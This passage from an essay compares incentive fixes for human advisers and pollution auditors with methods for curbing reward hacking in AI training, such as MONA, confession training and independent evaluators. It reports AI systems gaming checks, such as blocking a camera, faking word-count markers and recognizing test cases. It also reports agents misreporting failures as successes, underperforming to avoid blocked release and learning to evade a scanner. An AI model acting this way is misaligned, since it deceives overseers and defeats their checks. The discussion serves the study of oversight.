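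The overseer's quality matters a great deal. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined a simple game from the original study in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but can block the camera with a box and score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of games. With a perfect overseer, MONA cut this to zero, and the agent did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, the agent still didn't cheat, but in the best such run it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so it may have needed more training.

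Hourly fees have a cost in access too, because the client owes them even if she loses.

### A payer with no stake in the result

Another option is to change who chooses and pays the adviser. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired the auditors themselves. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take the readings.

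Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around two cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
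- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard, often with readings just below the limit. The new rules cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

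This is strong evidence that changing an auditor's incentives can change the reports and the conduct they describe. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment and repeat readings each contributed.

The second-year bonus was also payment by results, but it did no harm because it rewarded agreement with an independent measurement, not an outcome the plant wanted. Such a bonus is harder to design for an expert witness. A court could ask a second economist to estimate lost profits, but if the two disagreed, the court still wouldn't know whom to reward.

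AI evaluation resembles the old Gujarat system in that developers generally decide which outside groups may test an unreleased model, how much time they get and what they can see. Payment is less of a problem for some evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, has said it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. The British government funds the AI Security Institute. But even an evaluator that charges nothing has a reason to be lenient if a developer could respond to an unfavorable report by denying it access to the next model.

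A government could copy the Gujarat rules by charging developers a levy, assigning evaluators at random and paying a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating the tests would be easier than in Gujarat, where the typical repeat reading came ten days after the audit and emissions could have changed in between. A second evaluator can test the same version of a model. But few groups have the skill for this work, so random assignment would sometimes pick a weak one. Developers would also have to show unreleased models to more outsiders, which would increase the risk of leaks.

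### Rewarding honesty separately

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another approach for employers who want to keep strong incentives, which is to put easily measured tasks in one job with a large bonus and hard-to-measure tasks in another with a small bonus or none. If the law allowed it, a defendant could pay one lawyer by result to try the case and another a flat fee to advise on plea offers. But he would have to pay two lawyers, and the adviser would depend on the trial lawyer for much of her knowledge of the evidence.

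OpenAI has tried something similar within a single model. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed them, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward depends only on whether the confession is honest, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and then confesses still keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the confession.

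*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this should produce honest reports even if the model can sometimes fool the grader. In its example, an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance, so training favors the cheat. If the model then denied cheating in its confession, it might again fool the grader half the time. But it can easily point to the cheat in its code, and the grader can easily check.

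Suppose the model has already earned 1 point by cheating, and the grader accepts an admission of the cheat 90% of the time. With separate rewards, the model averages 1.9 points in total if it admits the cheat and 1.5 if it denies it. If the model lost the original point by admitting the cheat, it would average only 0.9, and denying it would earn more.

OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all such failures.

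Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and did not report it in its confession in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported is higher. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have left 22% of those violations unreported. OpenAI found that most of these omissions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. It calls the work a small-scale proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

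Results since then have been mixed. Barak and colleagues found that further training made the model much more likely to identify what it had done wrong. The model seemed to do worse on a test that gave it a reason to fail deliberately, because a high score would stop its release. It often admitted giving wrong answers on that test but not why. In many of their comparisons, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning detected more misbehavior than a monitor reading its confession. Confessions can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

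*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a broader reason not to rely on self-reports. When researchers described a situation and asked models how they would behave, the answers barely correlated with what the models actually did (0.04) and understated harmful conduct. Predicting one's behavior is harder than reporting what one has just done, so this is only indirect evidence about confessions.

Confessions probably work best when a cheat leaves evidence the model can point to. A settlement adviser that tells a client the chance of winning is 65% when its own estimate is 55% leaves none, and its claim that the advice was fair is as hard to check as the advice itself. Separating the rewards can also fail if a developer discards versions of a model that confess to too much, because the developer is then penalizing admissions of failure again.

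Training a model to confess changes the same parameters it uses for its main work, which could make it worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of additional parameters and switching them off while the model writes its main answer. This separation is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea of splitting work into two jobs.

### Improving the checker instead

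The substitutes have different costs, and none of them addresses all the problems that outcome reward can cause.

| Substitute | Main cost | What it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of important steps | Speed and staff time | Cheating that a person can see; decisions about people who didn't choose the agent, if the approver has no stake |
| Process reward, including MONA | Capability, and the effort of judging each step | Partial results that would otherwise score nothing; cheating that takes several steps; gradual changes in what a user wants |
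| Independent choice and payment of evaluators | Money, and wider access to secret models | Biased evidence; decisions about people who didn't choose the decision-maker |
| Separate reward for honesty | More training, and possibly some capability | Misleading reports; cheating that the model can recognize |

Changing what a user wants is the hardest problem to fix with these methods, because even MONA doesn't stop flattery that works at once.

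A developer could instead keep rewarding results and check them better. Outcome reward lets a model find methods that no overseer would have thought to approve, as AlphaGo did in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. Outcome reward also doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate.

The coding agent that repaired a shop's sales-tax program shows how a better checker can help. Of its eight attempts, two were full repairs, one cheated by recognizing the test orders, three were honest partial repairs, and two were failures reported as successes. The original checker rewarded the cheat as much as a full repair. Suppose the developer adds hidden test orders and gives half a point for an honestly reported partial repair. The average score is then 0.4375. Subtracting that average from each score gives the weights used in the update, which are +0.5625 for a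 full repair, +0.0625 for an honest partial repair, and −0.4375 for the cheat and the false reports. Training now discourages the cheat and slightly encourages honest partial work, without slowing the finished agent or limiting it to methods an overseer understands.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the developer has started to measure the second task and can now reward both tasks. A lawyer's client can't do this, because nobody can rerun the client's case with the plea offer accepted.

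Better checking has limits, though, because an agent trained against an imperfect monitor can learn to evade it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a weak antibiotic that leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In their example, an agent told to make money sends malicious code in phishing emails. If a scanner catches the code and the developer trains against the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code to get past it. The developer can keep some checks out of the training reward and use them only to test the finished model. But if she keeps retraining until the model passes those checks, she also selects for models that evade them.

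A checker also needs a correct answer to compare against, or a good substitute for one. The developer can work out the right tax on a thousand hidden orders, but she can't work out the right answer for the woman with the $90,000 offer.
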